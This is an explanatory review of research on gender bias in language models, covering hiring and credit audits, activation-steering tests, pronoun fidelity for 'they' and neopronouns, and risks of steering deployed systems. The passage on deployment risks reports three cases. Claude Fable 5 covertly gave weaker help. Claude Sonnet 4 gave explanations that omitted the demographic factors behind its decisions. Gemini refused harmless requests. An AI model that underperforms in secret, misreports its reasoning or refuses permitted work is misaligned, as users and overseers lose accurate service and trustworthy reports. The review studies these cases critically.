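If a model interviews men and women with identical resumes at the same rate, gender has no average effect on those decisions, but it may still affect many of them individually. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the man in 1,750 pairs of identical resumes and the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs produced a gap of 1.92 percentage points, which implies about 48,000 pairs in total. The model therefore gave the two candidates different answers in about 5% of pairs. If the two counts had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but thousands of decisions would still have depended on the candidate's gender or on chance.

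The relative size of a gap also depends on how selective the employer is. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 86.9% of women and 80.2% of men in the simple test. With Meta's details and the demand for the top 10%, it accepted 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men. The gap was 6 to 7 points in both tests, but in the second a woman was twice as likely as a man to get an interview.

A model can also interview men and women at equal rates without picking the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each are qualified. A model interviews 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 50 women, 25 of them qualified. The rates are equal, but a qualified man has a 90% chance of an interview and a qualified woman has a 50% chance. A model that chose at random would also have equal rates. Testing whether a model picks the right people requires knowing which candidates were qualified, and the resumes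 that Karvonen and Marks used didn't come with that information.

A model can pass men and women at nearly equal rates but racial groups at unequal ones. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on about 10,000 real applications with personal details removed. GPT-4o gave a passing score to 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men, but to 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American ones. The ratio of the lower racial rate to the higher is 0.774, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Unlike the matched resumes, these applications came from people with different careers, so the unequal rates could partly reflect differences in qualifications. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and their own product did best overall.

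Many employers rank candidates, so the order matters as well as who passes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) tested one example with 100 candidates, five jobs and ten demographic changes. Scores, the makeup of the shortlist and error rates stayed within the chosen limits. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking, and of the ranking's quality, gave borderline results that the other measures missed. One borderline result came from the neutral version of the resumes, so not every change in rank is evidence of bias.

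### Varying gender to test a decision

Tests that change a name or pronoun can find only the bias that those particular words trigger. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, therefore vary gender inside the model. They call this a white-box audit because it requires access to the activations. The text says that the person's gender is unknown or leaves it out, and the edit supplies it:

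x′ = x − [(x − n)·u] u + λv

Here n is the average activation for neutral texts, u is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and v is the same direction scaled for each model. The subtraction moves the activation to the neutral position, and λ then moves it towards female (up to 1) or male (down to −1). v is scaled so that raising λ by 1 corresponds to raising the disparity score from their earlier work by about 1.

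The test runs each case with eleven values of λ and fits a straight line to the results. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the average probability of a bad credit rating is 40% at λ = −1, 35% at 0 and 30% at 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ. A model passes if the slope is close enough to zero, and the auditor decides how close is enough.

Cyberey and colleagues built four simulated tasks: judging a defendant from a sample of speech, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. The loan task used 1,000 real applicant profiles from a German dataset, with details such as credit history, savings and employment. For comparison, they also ran a text test, in which they wrote "female" or "male" in each profile. The table shows the gender results in percentage points. A negative number means women received fewer bad credit ratings.

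| Model | Text test, "female" or "male" | Steering | Steering, second vector | Text test, strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

Llama's decisions hardly depended on gender in the ordinary text test but clearly favoured women in the steering test. Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, seemed to favour men slightly in the first test and women in the second. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because the text test compares the two genders, while the steering-test slope measures the change over only half the distance between λ = −1 and λ = 1. Doubling Llama's slope gives a difference of about 10 points between the two ends.

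In admissions and medicine, most models showed gaps below 1 point with either method. The two methods' results differed most on the speech task, which concerned race. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the gap in convictions was 2.9 points in a text test based on dialect and 19.7 points with steering.

### Could a fair model fail this test?

A steering vector may change more than gender. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing gender and the second caution with money. Suppose also that a fair model rates borrowers only by the second. An ideal gender vector would be (1, 0). But if the texts about women used to build the vector describe more cautious people than the texts about men, it might be (1, 0.2). Moving λ from −1 to 1 would then raise every applicant's caution number by 0.4. The audit would report a bias in favour of women, although changing an applicant's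 gender in the text would make no difference.

The concern is realistic, because the vector came from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. Cyberey and colleagues include stereotyped traits on purpose, arguing that a model can discriminate through what it associates with women as well as through words like "female". That reason holds if the model infers caution when it learns that an applicant is a woman, but not if caution is in the vector only because of the sentences used to build it.

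The results with names are the best evidence that the bias is real. Using American birth records, the researchers added names to the loan profiles and left out any other mention of gender. When they used only the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap was −4.26 points, close to the steering result. A name isn't a description of how careful someone is with money, so if it changes the rating, the association comes from the model. In Fin-Llama3, names and steering also showed bias in the same direction.

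Names carry other information, though, such as age and ethnicity. Llama's gap shrank from −4.26 to −1.26 when the set also included names that were about 90% female or male. A modest change in how gendered the names are seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, so names given only to girls may be unusual in other ways that affect the rating. In Qwen, the most gendered names instead gave a slightly smaller gap than the wider set.

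Cyberey and colleagues repeated the test with a second vector, built from texts by people who had stated their gender. The results were similar in Llama, where the two vectors were almost parallel (a cosine similarity of 0.97), but Ministral's score changed from −2.36 to −0.93. For Saul-7B, the racial gap in convictions was 19.7 points with the first vector and 4.6 with the second, perhaps because the vectors came from different layers. Where the vectors agree, the result doesn't depend on one dataset, but both could still contain the same stereotype.

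The researchers also checked whether steering changed how the model used the other facts about an applicant. For each fact they computed a Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output that one variable explains:

index = variance of the average output for each value of the variable / total variance of the output

In Llama, the index for credit history was 0.33 before steering and 0.34 after it. Steering didn't change the index of any important variable by more than 0.01 in any of the models, whereas adding names changed some by up to 0.07. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that the vector isolates gender well.

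However, this check can't settle the objection. If steering makes the model equally more cautious about every applicant, all the ratings shift by the same amount, so the variation between applicants doesn't change, and neither do the Sobol' indices. In the example with the vector (1, 0.2), the fair model would pass the Sobol' check and still fail the audit.

The low admissions scores are more helpful, because a vector that made everyone seem more competent should have raised admission rates, but Llama's score there was only −0.21. A general trait like competence is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's credit result, though a narrower one like caution with money still could. Researchers could test this by building a second vector from texts about cautious and careless people of unstated gender, removing its overlap with the gender vector, and repeating the audit.

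### A dictator game

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, removed such overlaps before steering Llama-3.1-8B. In the dictator game, a player with $20 decides how much to give to another player. In some versions, the player can also take money. Ma varied the player's gender and age, whether taking was possible, and whether the two would meet afterwards. In 1,000 games with the unedited model, it worked out the final amounts correctly in 571. In those 571 games, the odds of transferring money were 1.24 times as high for female players as for male players, but the difference was not statistically significant.

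Ma took the difference in means between female and male characters and removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables. Ma then projected the result onto a decision vector, the difference between games in which the model gave $10 and games in which it gave nothing. Ma added this projection to the residual stream at 31 layers, one at a time, with 61 strengths from −30 to 30, and ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations of layer and strength.

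The effect of being female was significant in 320 combinations (17%). In 315 of those, female characters were more likely to transfer money, even when the edit was meant to steer away from "female". The strength of the edit barely correlated with the size of the effect (less than 0.05). Ma takes the significant results as evidence that steering can substantially influence the decision, but acknowledges that they show no clear pattern.

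The projection probably explains why. Projecting any vector onto a line produces a vector along that line, so a vector for age or for meeting afterwards would have produced the same direction, differing only in length and perhaps sign. The edit therefore applied the same push, towards or away from giving, to male and female characters. There is little reason to expect the difference between them to change in proportion to the strength of that push.

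Chance could account for much of the rest. In the unedited games, the estimated gender effect is 0.21 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of about 0.19, calculated from the confidence interval. If the true effect were about 0.2 in every combination and the edits did not change it, roughly a fifth of the tests would still be significant, nearly all of them positive, which is close to what Ma found. These results are a good reason to check that an effect grows with the strength of the edit and reverses when the edit is reversed.

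### Search results

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) ran a check of this kind on search models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*. These models turn a query and a document into lists of numbers and use the dot product of the two lists as a relevance score. They used 118 queries that don't mention gender, with documents in male, female and neutral versions. For the query "career opportunities nurse", one document explains why nursing is a great career for women, for men or for "you", depending on the version. The neutral versions tended to score highest, followed by the male versions and then the female ones.

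Chen and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference between the male and female versions of the documents and added it in two places. Adding it to the gendered word's entry in the first table shrank the gap in scores between the versions, whether they steered towards male or female. A vector that represented only gender should have widened the gap in one of those directions. They suggest that the edit may have acted as noise that obscured the gendered word. Scores can therefore become more equal just because the model has lost information.

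As expected, adding the vector to a few attention heads in the last layer favoured female documents in one direction and male documents in the other. But the same heads also help match words in the query with words in the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document scored well partly because it contained "partner". Editing these heads might therefore make the ranking fairer but less relevant, so a test should measure both fairness and relevance.

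### Patients' gender

In medicine, gender is sometimes relevant to the decision. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed how OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, internally represented patients' gender. They first asked the model to describe typical patients. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients it described, compared with about 76% of actual patients in American studies. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figure was 98%, compared with about 64% in reality.

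They then recorded the output of the feedforward block at layer 18 for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male". While the model wrote about a disease, they replaced the block's output at the end of the disease's name with this recorded output. At its normal size it had little effect, but when they doubled it, the model described every patient as a man. In one example, Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became John Smith, aged 45, with the same high blood pressure and diabetes. The text was about as fluent as before.

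Using the activation for "prostate" in "prostate cancer" also made all the patients male. With a larger multiplier, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 new sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. This is evidence that the model uses similar information about gender in medical and ordinary text. But the edit overcorrects, because an entirely male group is further from the true share for multiple sclerosis than one that is 94% female. To match that share, one would have to apply the edit to only about one description in five.

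Ahsan and colleagues also used the edit to test how a patient's gender affects judgements of depression risk. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, none of which mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". They then gave each patient a gender by inserting the activation for "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. They subtracted the share of patients judged at risk as men from the share judged at risk as women.

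They report that the inserted gender influenced the predictions. In one sample, the model with the female activation cited "her eviction from her apartment" among the signs of risk, while in a sample with the male activation it found no direct indication of risk. The objection to the credit audit applies here too, since the activation for "Female" may carry associations with emotion or illness. All the summaries also described women, and may still have contained clues to gender after the gendered words were removed.

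Even a real dependence on gender would be hard to judge here. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a model that predicts a higher risk for women may be using accurate information. But if doctors overlook depression in men, the model would repeat their mistake. Making the rates equal for men and women would not by itself reveal which patients the model had misjudged, because that would require knowing who later became depressed.

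The aim is clearer when gender has no bearing on the right answer. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) steers models that classify clinical notes and swaps the patient's gender to check whether a model relies on irrelevant details. The method reduced but did not eliminate errors caused by such details, and the paper recommends further validation before any clinical use.

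## What do these experiments say about people who are neither "he" nor "she"?

Most of the experiments so far compare only women and men, which is typical of the field. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, more than 93% of which treated gender as having two categories. This limits what we can conclude about people who use "they", people who use newer pronouns such as "xe" (neopronouns), and anyone whose gender the text doesn't give.

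### One line with two ends

Researchers introduce the two gender categories when they collect words or texts in male and female pairs. An and colleagues subtracted the midpoint of each word pair, such as "she" and "he", from both words and looked for the main direction in which the results varied. The subtraction places the two words at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, regardless of where "they" lies in the model. In Mistral-7B, two directions seemed to capture gender better than one, but both would still have come only from words for women and men.

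Some papers then call the middle of the line neutral. *GRADIEND* (2025) trains a feature to tell "she" from "he" and describes values near zero this way, even when they come from words like "woman" and "man" that the feature has failed to separate. In *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of a Dutch model, there is no middle. Its classifier labels every activation male or female, and a value of exactly zero counts as female. (Dutch adds a complication, since "zij" can mean "she" or "they".)

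An affine edit to the midpoint makes sense if the aim is to treat women and men alike, but the model may represent a person who uses "they" somewhere else. In the two-number example, the midpoint between text about women and text about men is (0, 1.5). Suppose text about people who use "they" averages (−3, 5.5). Its position along the gender direction is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.6 × 5.5 = 0.9, the same as the midpoint's, but it is 5 away from the midpoint, as far as the averages for women and men are from each other. Moving "nurse" to the midpoint's position along the gender direction would barely bring it closer to the "they" average (from 5.3 away to 5.2).

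### Where does a model place "they"?

When Cyberey and colleagues steered Qwen-1.8B, "they" was most probable near λ = 0 and became less probable in both directions. This doesn't establish that "they" lies between "he" and "she", because the same pattern would appear even if steering had no effect on the score of "they". The probabilities of the three pronouns share a fixed total, so "they" can become less probable when only the other scores change. For example, if all three scores start equal, raising "she" by 2 and lowering "he" by 2 cuts the probability of "they" from 33% to 12%.

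*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a test in which the probability of "they" was low but constant across professions, as if it did not depend on whether a profession was associated with "he" or "she". In the smallest GPT-2 model, however, the highest probability of "they" was 21 times the lowest, not much less than the ratio of 29 for "he".

The search models that Chen and colleagues studied are evidence against the idea that neutral text is represented midway between male and female text. Their scores are dot products, so a neutral document represented halfway between its male and female versions would score exactly halfway between them. Instead, the neutral versions tended to score highest, partly because they shared words with the query.

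Language models often lean masculine when a word doesn't specify a gender. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, hid "person" or "people" in sentences from novels and classified by gender the five replacements that RoBERTa, an older model, ranked most likely. In general fiction, 52.4% of the replacements were neutral, 14.9% masculine and 7.5% feminine. The lean is stronger in translation. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), two models chose a masculine form about 85% of the time when the original gave no gender but the translation did.

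A text's topic can also affect its position. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, found that abstract words had more masculine associations than concrete ones in all 12 models they tested. The correlation was weak (0.17 on average), but it held when they excluded words for people. A midpoint position might therefore reflect a mix of topics and have little to do with anyone's gender.

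These results don't show how a model represents a particular person who uses "they", because the activation at "they" may mainly represent a group of people. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports that a classifier using BERT activations distinguished singular "they" from plural "they" less well than it distinguished "he" from plural "they".

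### Does a model keep using the pronoun it has seen?

A model can be useful to people who use "they" without a clear internal direction for that pronoun, as long as it keeps using the pronouns it has been given. Early results were poor. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain and Dev (2023) stated a person's pronouns and had models fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence. Average accuracy was 34.2% for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.7% for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that most models replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she" rather than "they".

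In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that used a person's pronoun instead of stating what it was. In one passage, an accountant has eaten a big meal, so "her" stomach is full, and the next sentence has a blank where the accountant's pronoun belongs. They tested 37 model versions with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models had to choose among "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in the right grammatical form. Guessing would score 25%, and people scored 99.8%.

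Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower again for "they" and "xe". Later work often describes "xe" as the hardest of the four, but this depends on the model. Among models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, those with more than about 6.7 billion parameters did better on "xe" than on "they". A Llama model with 13 billion parameters reached 96% on "xe". "They" may be harder for these models because it usually refers to several people, while "xe" refers only to one.

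The models did much worse when the passage mentioned someone else. One extra sentence, about a taxpayer with a different pronoun, lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. After five such sentences, Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time. Even the high scores may overstate the models' ability, because the correct pronoun always came first in the passage and a model could copy it.

### Reasoning, repetition or stereotype?

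*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the causes of these errors inside newer models. It used passages in which different causes lead to different answers. Suppose the opening sentence calls a technician "they", the passage then calls a customer "she", and the model's stereotype of a technician is "he". A model that has linked the technician to the stated pronoun will answer "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun will answer "she", and one that relies on the stereotype will answer "he".

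The answer alone is only indirect evidence of what the model computed, so they also used a causal search called Boundless Distributed Alignment Search. It extends the earlier swaps between paired sentences from a single direction to a block of several. To look for the link to the stated pronoun, they used a version in which the customer is "he":

1. Run the model on this passage and on another in which the technician is "she".
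2. At one layer, rotate both activations, so that information spread over many entries can come together in a few.
3. Replace a block of the first activation's rotated entries with the same block from the second, and rotate back.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the pronoun.

If the block carries the link, the answer should change to "she", which neither repetition nor the stereotype would produce. Training adjusts the rotation and the size of the block so that such predictions hold as often as possible.

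Trinley and colleagues found a block for each of the three causes in all six models they searched this way. At the best layer, the predictions were correct in 60% to 100% of cases. They then tried each block on passages designed to isolate the other causes. In Gemma-2-9B, the repetition block succeeded on 99% of the passages designed for it and on at most 12% of the others. But the blocks for the stated pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same passages. The method therefore distinguishes repetition well but does not cleanly separate reasoning from bias.

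Tests on attention heads are consistent with this explanation. In the smallest OLMo model, switching off 11 heads that seemed to copy an occupation and its pronoun together lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that repetition had been overriding the right answer. Each test used 50 examples.

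Trinley and colleagues also combined the three causes into a formula for the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", and report that it accounts for 91.5% to 99.5% of behaviour across ten models. These percentages measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, not how many answers the formula explains, and a poor explanation can also score highly. In OLMo-32B, the link to the stated pronoun alone scored 98.0%, against 99.1% for all three causes. Leaving out a cause is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, dropping repetition and the stereotype lowered the similarity from 91.5% to 70.0%, but dropping the link to the stated pronoun did not lower it.

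If a stereotype and a stated pronoun share part of an activation, a gender edit that removes the stereotype at "technician" might also weaken the information that this technician uses "they". Trinley and colleagues did not test such an edit. They also left out the neopronoun "xe", because models usually split neopronouns into several tokens.

### When a model rewrites a text

People often ask chatbots to make a message more formal or funnier, and the rewrite should keep everyone's pronouns. *ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 640 short texts by 100 English speakers. Each text refers to its main character by a name, occupation, title or family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now outdated, rewrote every text once as journalism and once as humour.

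The models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time when the original used "he" or "she", but when it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", usually following a stereotype. With neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often than "she". In one text that refers to a Mrs. Thompson as "they" throughout, GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. Errors were most common with titles and family terms, though "Mrs." is strong evidence for "she" when a text has no pronoun.

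Some rewrites turned one person into several. A roofer referred to as "they" became "these guys", and a Mr. Jackson became "the Jacksons". Others replaced "he" with neutral wording, but only where "he" went against a stereotype, as with a male florist, or where no strong stereotype applied. Kotek and colleagues didn't count this replacement as an error, although they note that it can misgender someone who has asked for a gendered pronoun. An edit that made "they" more likely everywhere would carry the same risk.

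In a separate article on the study, Kotek concludes that models have become less likely to misgender people but much more likely to assign a gender to someone who had none. The study included no earlier models, so its results support the contrast between the two kinds of text but not a change over time. Kotek also writes that reviewers wanted more models and prompts, and expects these would give the same results.

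Neutral wording can also leave a stereotype intact. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) describes steering a small Gemma-3 model's response to the sentence "Boys are careless". The model generated the claim that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility. Five of the 47 outputs kept a stereotype in this way.

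### Does removing stereotypes change how a model constructs gender?

Hafner and colleagues argue that even completely removing a model's association between women and nursing would leave a deeper problem. The model might still assume that everyone is a man or a woman, and that a person's body determines which. A test of stereotypes would not detect either assumption. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that language helps to create gender categories as well as describing them. As an example, they point out that earlier researchers working on word embeddings deliberately kept an analogy linking "he" to prostate cancer and "she" to ovarian cancer, although some people who use "he" have ovaries.

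To test for these assumptions, they gave 16 open models prompts such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and four other terms. "A man" or "a woman" always came first, and larger models tied gender more closely to sex (a rank correlation of 0.89 with model size). This is weak evidence by itself, because "a man" is a much more common phrase than "genderqueer" and most people with typically male sex characteristics are men. A comparison with 47 random nouns provides stronger evidence. One model, T5-3B, consistently gave "nonbinary" and the four other terms lower probabilities than the median for nouns such as "windscreen", which don't make sense in the sentence.

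Hafner and colleagues warn that correcting a model using only the labels "man" and "woman" might distort or suppress its representations of other identities. They did not edit any models, so they have not tested this. In the two-number example, an edit that sets positions along the line to the midpoint would not move the "they" average at (−3, 5.5), which is already there. If that average lay elsewhere along the line, the edit would remove part of what distinguishes the "they" texts.

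Researchers who use two categories often describe their choice as a simplification. Veloso and Schütze explain that most related work is binary and that their models rarely predict neutral pronouns, but they acknowledge that the choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) says that its word list "imposes a binary framework" and that its method could include other categories, though this is untested. Calling the choice a simplification is reasonable when a paper makes claims only about women and men, as in an audit of credit ratings. It is a weaker defense when a paper says that an edit makes a model gender-neutral. Research on gender in these models should also explain why they give "they" a low probability.

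### An experiment with more than two categories

Matched texts are harder to write for "they". Changing "he" to "she" usually alters one word, but changing "he" to "they" can also alter the verb. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) gives the example of "when he grows up", which becomes "when they grow up". "His" can also become either "their" or "theirs". A direction built from such pairs might mostly represent plural grammar. Past-tense sentences avoid most of the verb changes, and adding a set of texts about groups would show how much of the direction represents the plural. The experiment would also need to separate texts about people whose gender is unknown from texts about non-binary people, since "they" can refer to both.

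With three groups, one line is no longer enough in general. The researcher needs two directions:

female–male direction = female average − male average

"they" direction = "they" average − midpoint of the female and male averages

In the example, these directions are (4, 3) and (−3, 4), which are perpendicular, so moving an activation along the first could bring it no closer to the "they" average than the midpoint is. Linear erasure requires all three averages to be equal, so it would have to remove both directions, and each further group could add another.

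The output also needs more than two categories. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) counts masculine, feminine and neutral words with separate lists, which is better than comparing only "he" with "she". But its neutral list includes "people" and "children", so a model that switched from one nurse to a group of nurses could appear to have become more neutral. A stricter test would introduce a nurse who uses "they", mention someone else, apply the edit, and check that the model still calls the nurse "they". For "xe", researchers could compare the probabilities of whole sentences, as Gautam and colleagues did, because this works even when a pronoun takes several tokens.

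People who use neopronouns should also check the texts. None of the writers for ProText used neopronouns, so Kotek and colleagues consulted eight people who often do. These eight confirmed that replacing "they" with a neopronoun would be a workable way to extend the dataset.

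## What could go wrong if a deployed system steers gender?

There is no public evidence that any company steers gender in a product people use. A few companies have sold or released tools that could do it, and one has described changing a commercial model at runtime for a different purpose. Most of the risks below are therefore projections from experiments and similar cases.

### Who can steer a model in use?

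In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, opened Ember, a service that let customers turn sparse autoencoder features up or down in Llama models. Its early users included the retailer Rakuten. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features connected with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before the release. Its list of removals doesn't mention gender or other demographic traits. A notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* announced the end of Ember's interface in February 2026, and a directory entry, API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, reports that the company is moving the work to another platform.

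In the same month, the start-up Guide Labs released an open model designed for steering. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that routes most of its predictions through about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 unlabelled ones. An operator can suppress or strengthen any of these concepts without retraining the model or changing the prompt. The published examples concern subjects such as landlord and tenant law. The company's publicity mentions gender only as something to understand or check. Guide Labs wants a loan officer to be able to verify whether a model relies on an applicant's gender. In PoweredbyAI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM*, the company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, uses gender as an example of a concept that a model can encode in an enormous number of ways.

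Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can steer it. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes a program with built-in steering for running one capable open model. Ramp, which makes software for business spending, built an internal steering playground on Google's Gemma 3 27B and tried 1,280 settings to make it work, according to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026). Customers of closed models can't do this because they don't have access to the activations. Goedecke adds that when the large developers want a model to behave differently, they just train it. The common open-source steering libraries also don't yet handle large models split across many processors, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026).

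The closest thing to evidence of commercial use comes from Anthropic. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its documentation said that the model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It is unclear from this wording which of the three Anthropic used. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized and made the restriction visible after a day of protest. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the original restriction modified the model's capabilities at runtime, and that its replacement passes such requests to a weaker model. None of this concerned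 gender, but it shows that a large provider was willing and able to make hidden changes of this general kind.

### The same mistake for everyone

A badly fitted steering vector changes how a model processes every request, whereas a recruiter who underrates women affects only the applicants that recruiter handles. The vector's mistakes may also all lean the same way. Even a vector that is right on average can be wrong in particular cases. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering the same layers for every input can reverse an answer that was already correct.

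Shared mistakes harm a person more than independent ones. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, a typical applicant has about a one in a thousand chance (0.5¹⁰) of being rejected by all ten. If they all rent the same model and give it the same resume and similar job descriptions, that chance could approach one in two. Each employer's statistics would look the same in both cases. Any shared model creates this problem, steered or not, but a steering vector would add another shared influence that none of the employers had chosen.

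In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot applied a general correction where it didn't belong. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, it included people of colour, and when they asked for a pope, it drew a woman. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

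Google gave few technical details, and outside observers suspected that the system added demographic words to users' prompts. Nothing suggests that it edited activations, but editing activations could fail in the same way. Showing women as well as men makes sense for "a doctor" but is a mistake for "a pope". Similarly, moving an activation to the midpoint may suit "the nurse" but harm "my brother, a nurse". Testing a correction only on requests that need it won't reveal these errors.

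### Can the steering part add a stereotype of its own?

Google meant to change who appeared in the pictures. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) studied a system whose steering changed this unintentionally. SteerViT takes an existing image encoder, a model that turns pictures into numbers, and adds six small layers that let a written prompt direct its attention. Given the prompt "the red car", it produces a heatmap that should be brightest over the red car.

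The researchers showed the steered model grids of two women and two men with the prompt "the person", which fits all four equally well. The heatmap was strongest over a woman 15.4% of the time. With the added layers switched off, the figure was 54.5%, but the prompt then has no effect on the encoder, so this figure measures which people stand out regardless of the prompt. In real photographs of women and men together, the steered model picked a woman 24.5% of the time, although women made up 48.8% of the people.

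The training captions explain part of this. Words like "person" and "someone" referred to a man in 63.0% of them, and the trained layers exaggerated this lean to 84.6%. The effect also changed direction as the steering got stronger. The share of women rose from 55.5% to 74.0% at three-tenths of full strength, then fell to 15.4% at full strength, so someone who tested only the weak setting would have concluded that the system favoured women.

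The model's gender errors also differed by race, which a test of gender alone would have missed. Given the phrase "the man" and pictures of four women of different races, the model chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time, when chance would give 25%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this either, because the model could recognize gender in single pictures with 94% to 99% accuracy for every race.

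Unlike the edits in this report, SteerViT uses steering layers that learned from more than two million captions and respond differently to each prompt. A steering vector is usually a fixed list of numbers computed from a much smaller set of texts. It can't pick up bias from captions it never saw, but it can accidentally pick up other differences between the texts about women and the texts about men. In both cases, testing the original model reveals little about the steering part. Azizi and colleagues largely fixed SteerViT's fault by retraining only the steering layers with a penalty for favouring anyone without a visual reason, which raised women's share to 51.1%. In a version that also learned to refuse prompts like "the criminal", women's share was 39.7%.

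### Would anyone notice?

People spotted the problem with Gemini's pictures of soldiers at once because the pictures were absurd. A steered hiring model would be harder to spot because its acceptances and rejections would look ordinary. The operator's prompt would be unchanged, so reading it would not reveal the steering. The model's explanations would be little help either. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations never mentioned race or gender when those details had changed its decisions.

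An edit that can't be detected from a single answer can be detected statistically, but only with a lot of data. Suppose an edit raises women's interview rate from 50% to 53%. An auditor would need about 4,300 independent decisions from the edited model, and as many from the unedited one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A rejected applicant has only one decision, and nobody outside the company has the unedited model. An auditor could compare matched resumes from men and women without the unedited model. This would reveal a gap between the groups, but not whether an edit had caused it.

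Edits that apply only sometimes are even harder to find. Anthropic estimated that its restriction on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outsider who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰), and might not have noticed that the answer was weakened. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, argues that a provider could in principle apply a hidden change to one demographic group, or even one person, and withdraw it just as quickly, but it gives no example of this happening. The Fable 5 case is partial evidence against the essay's pessimism, because the public learned of the change from Anthropic's own documentation and forced a reversal. But the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and a company that wanted to hide an edit could have left it out.

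### When the model guesses who is typing

The edits so far have concerned people in a text, but a chatbot can also represent the person writing to it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found such a representation inside Llama 2 13B Chat and let users see and change it.

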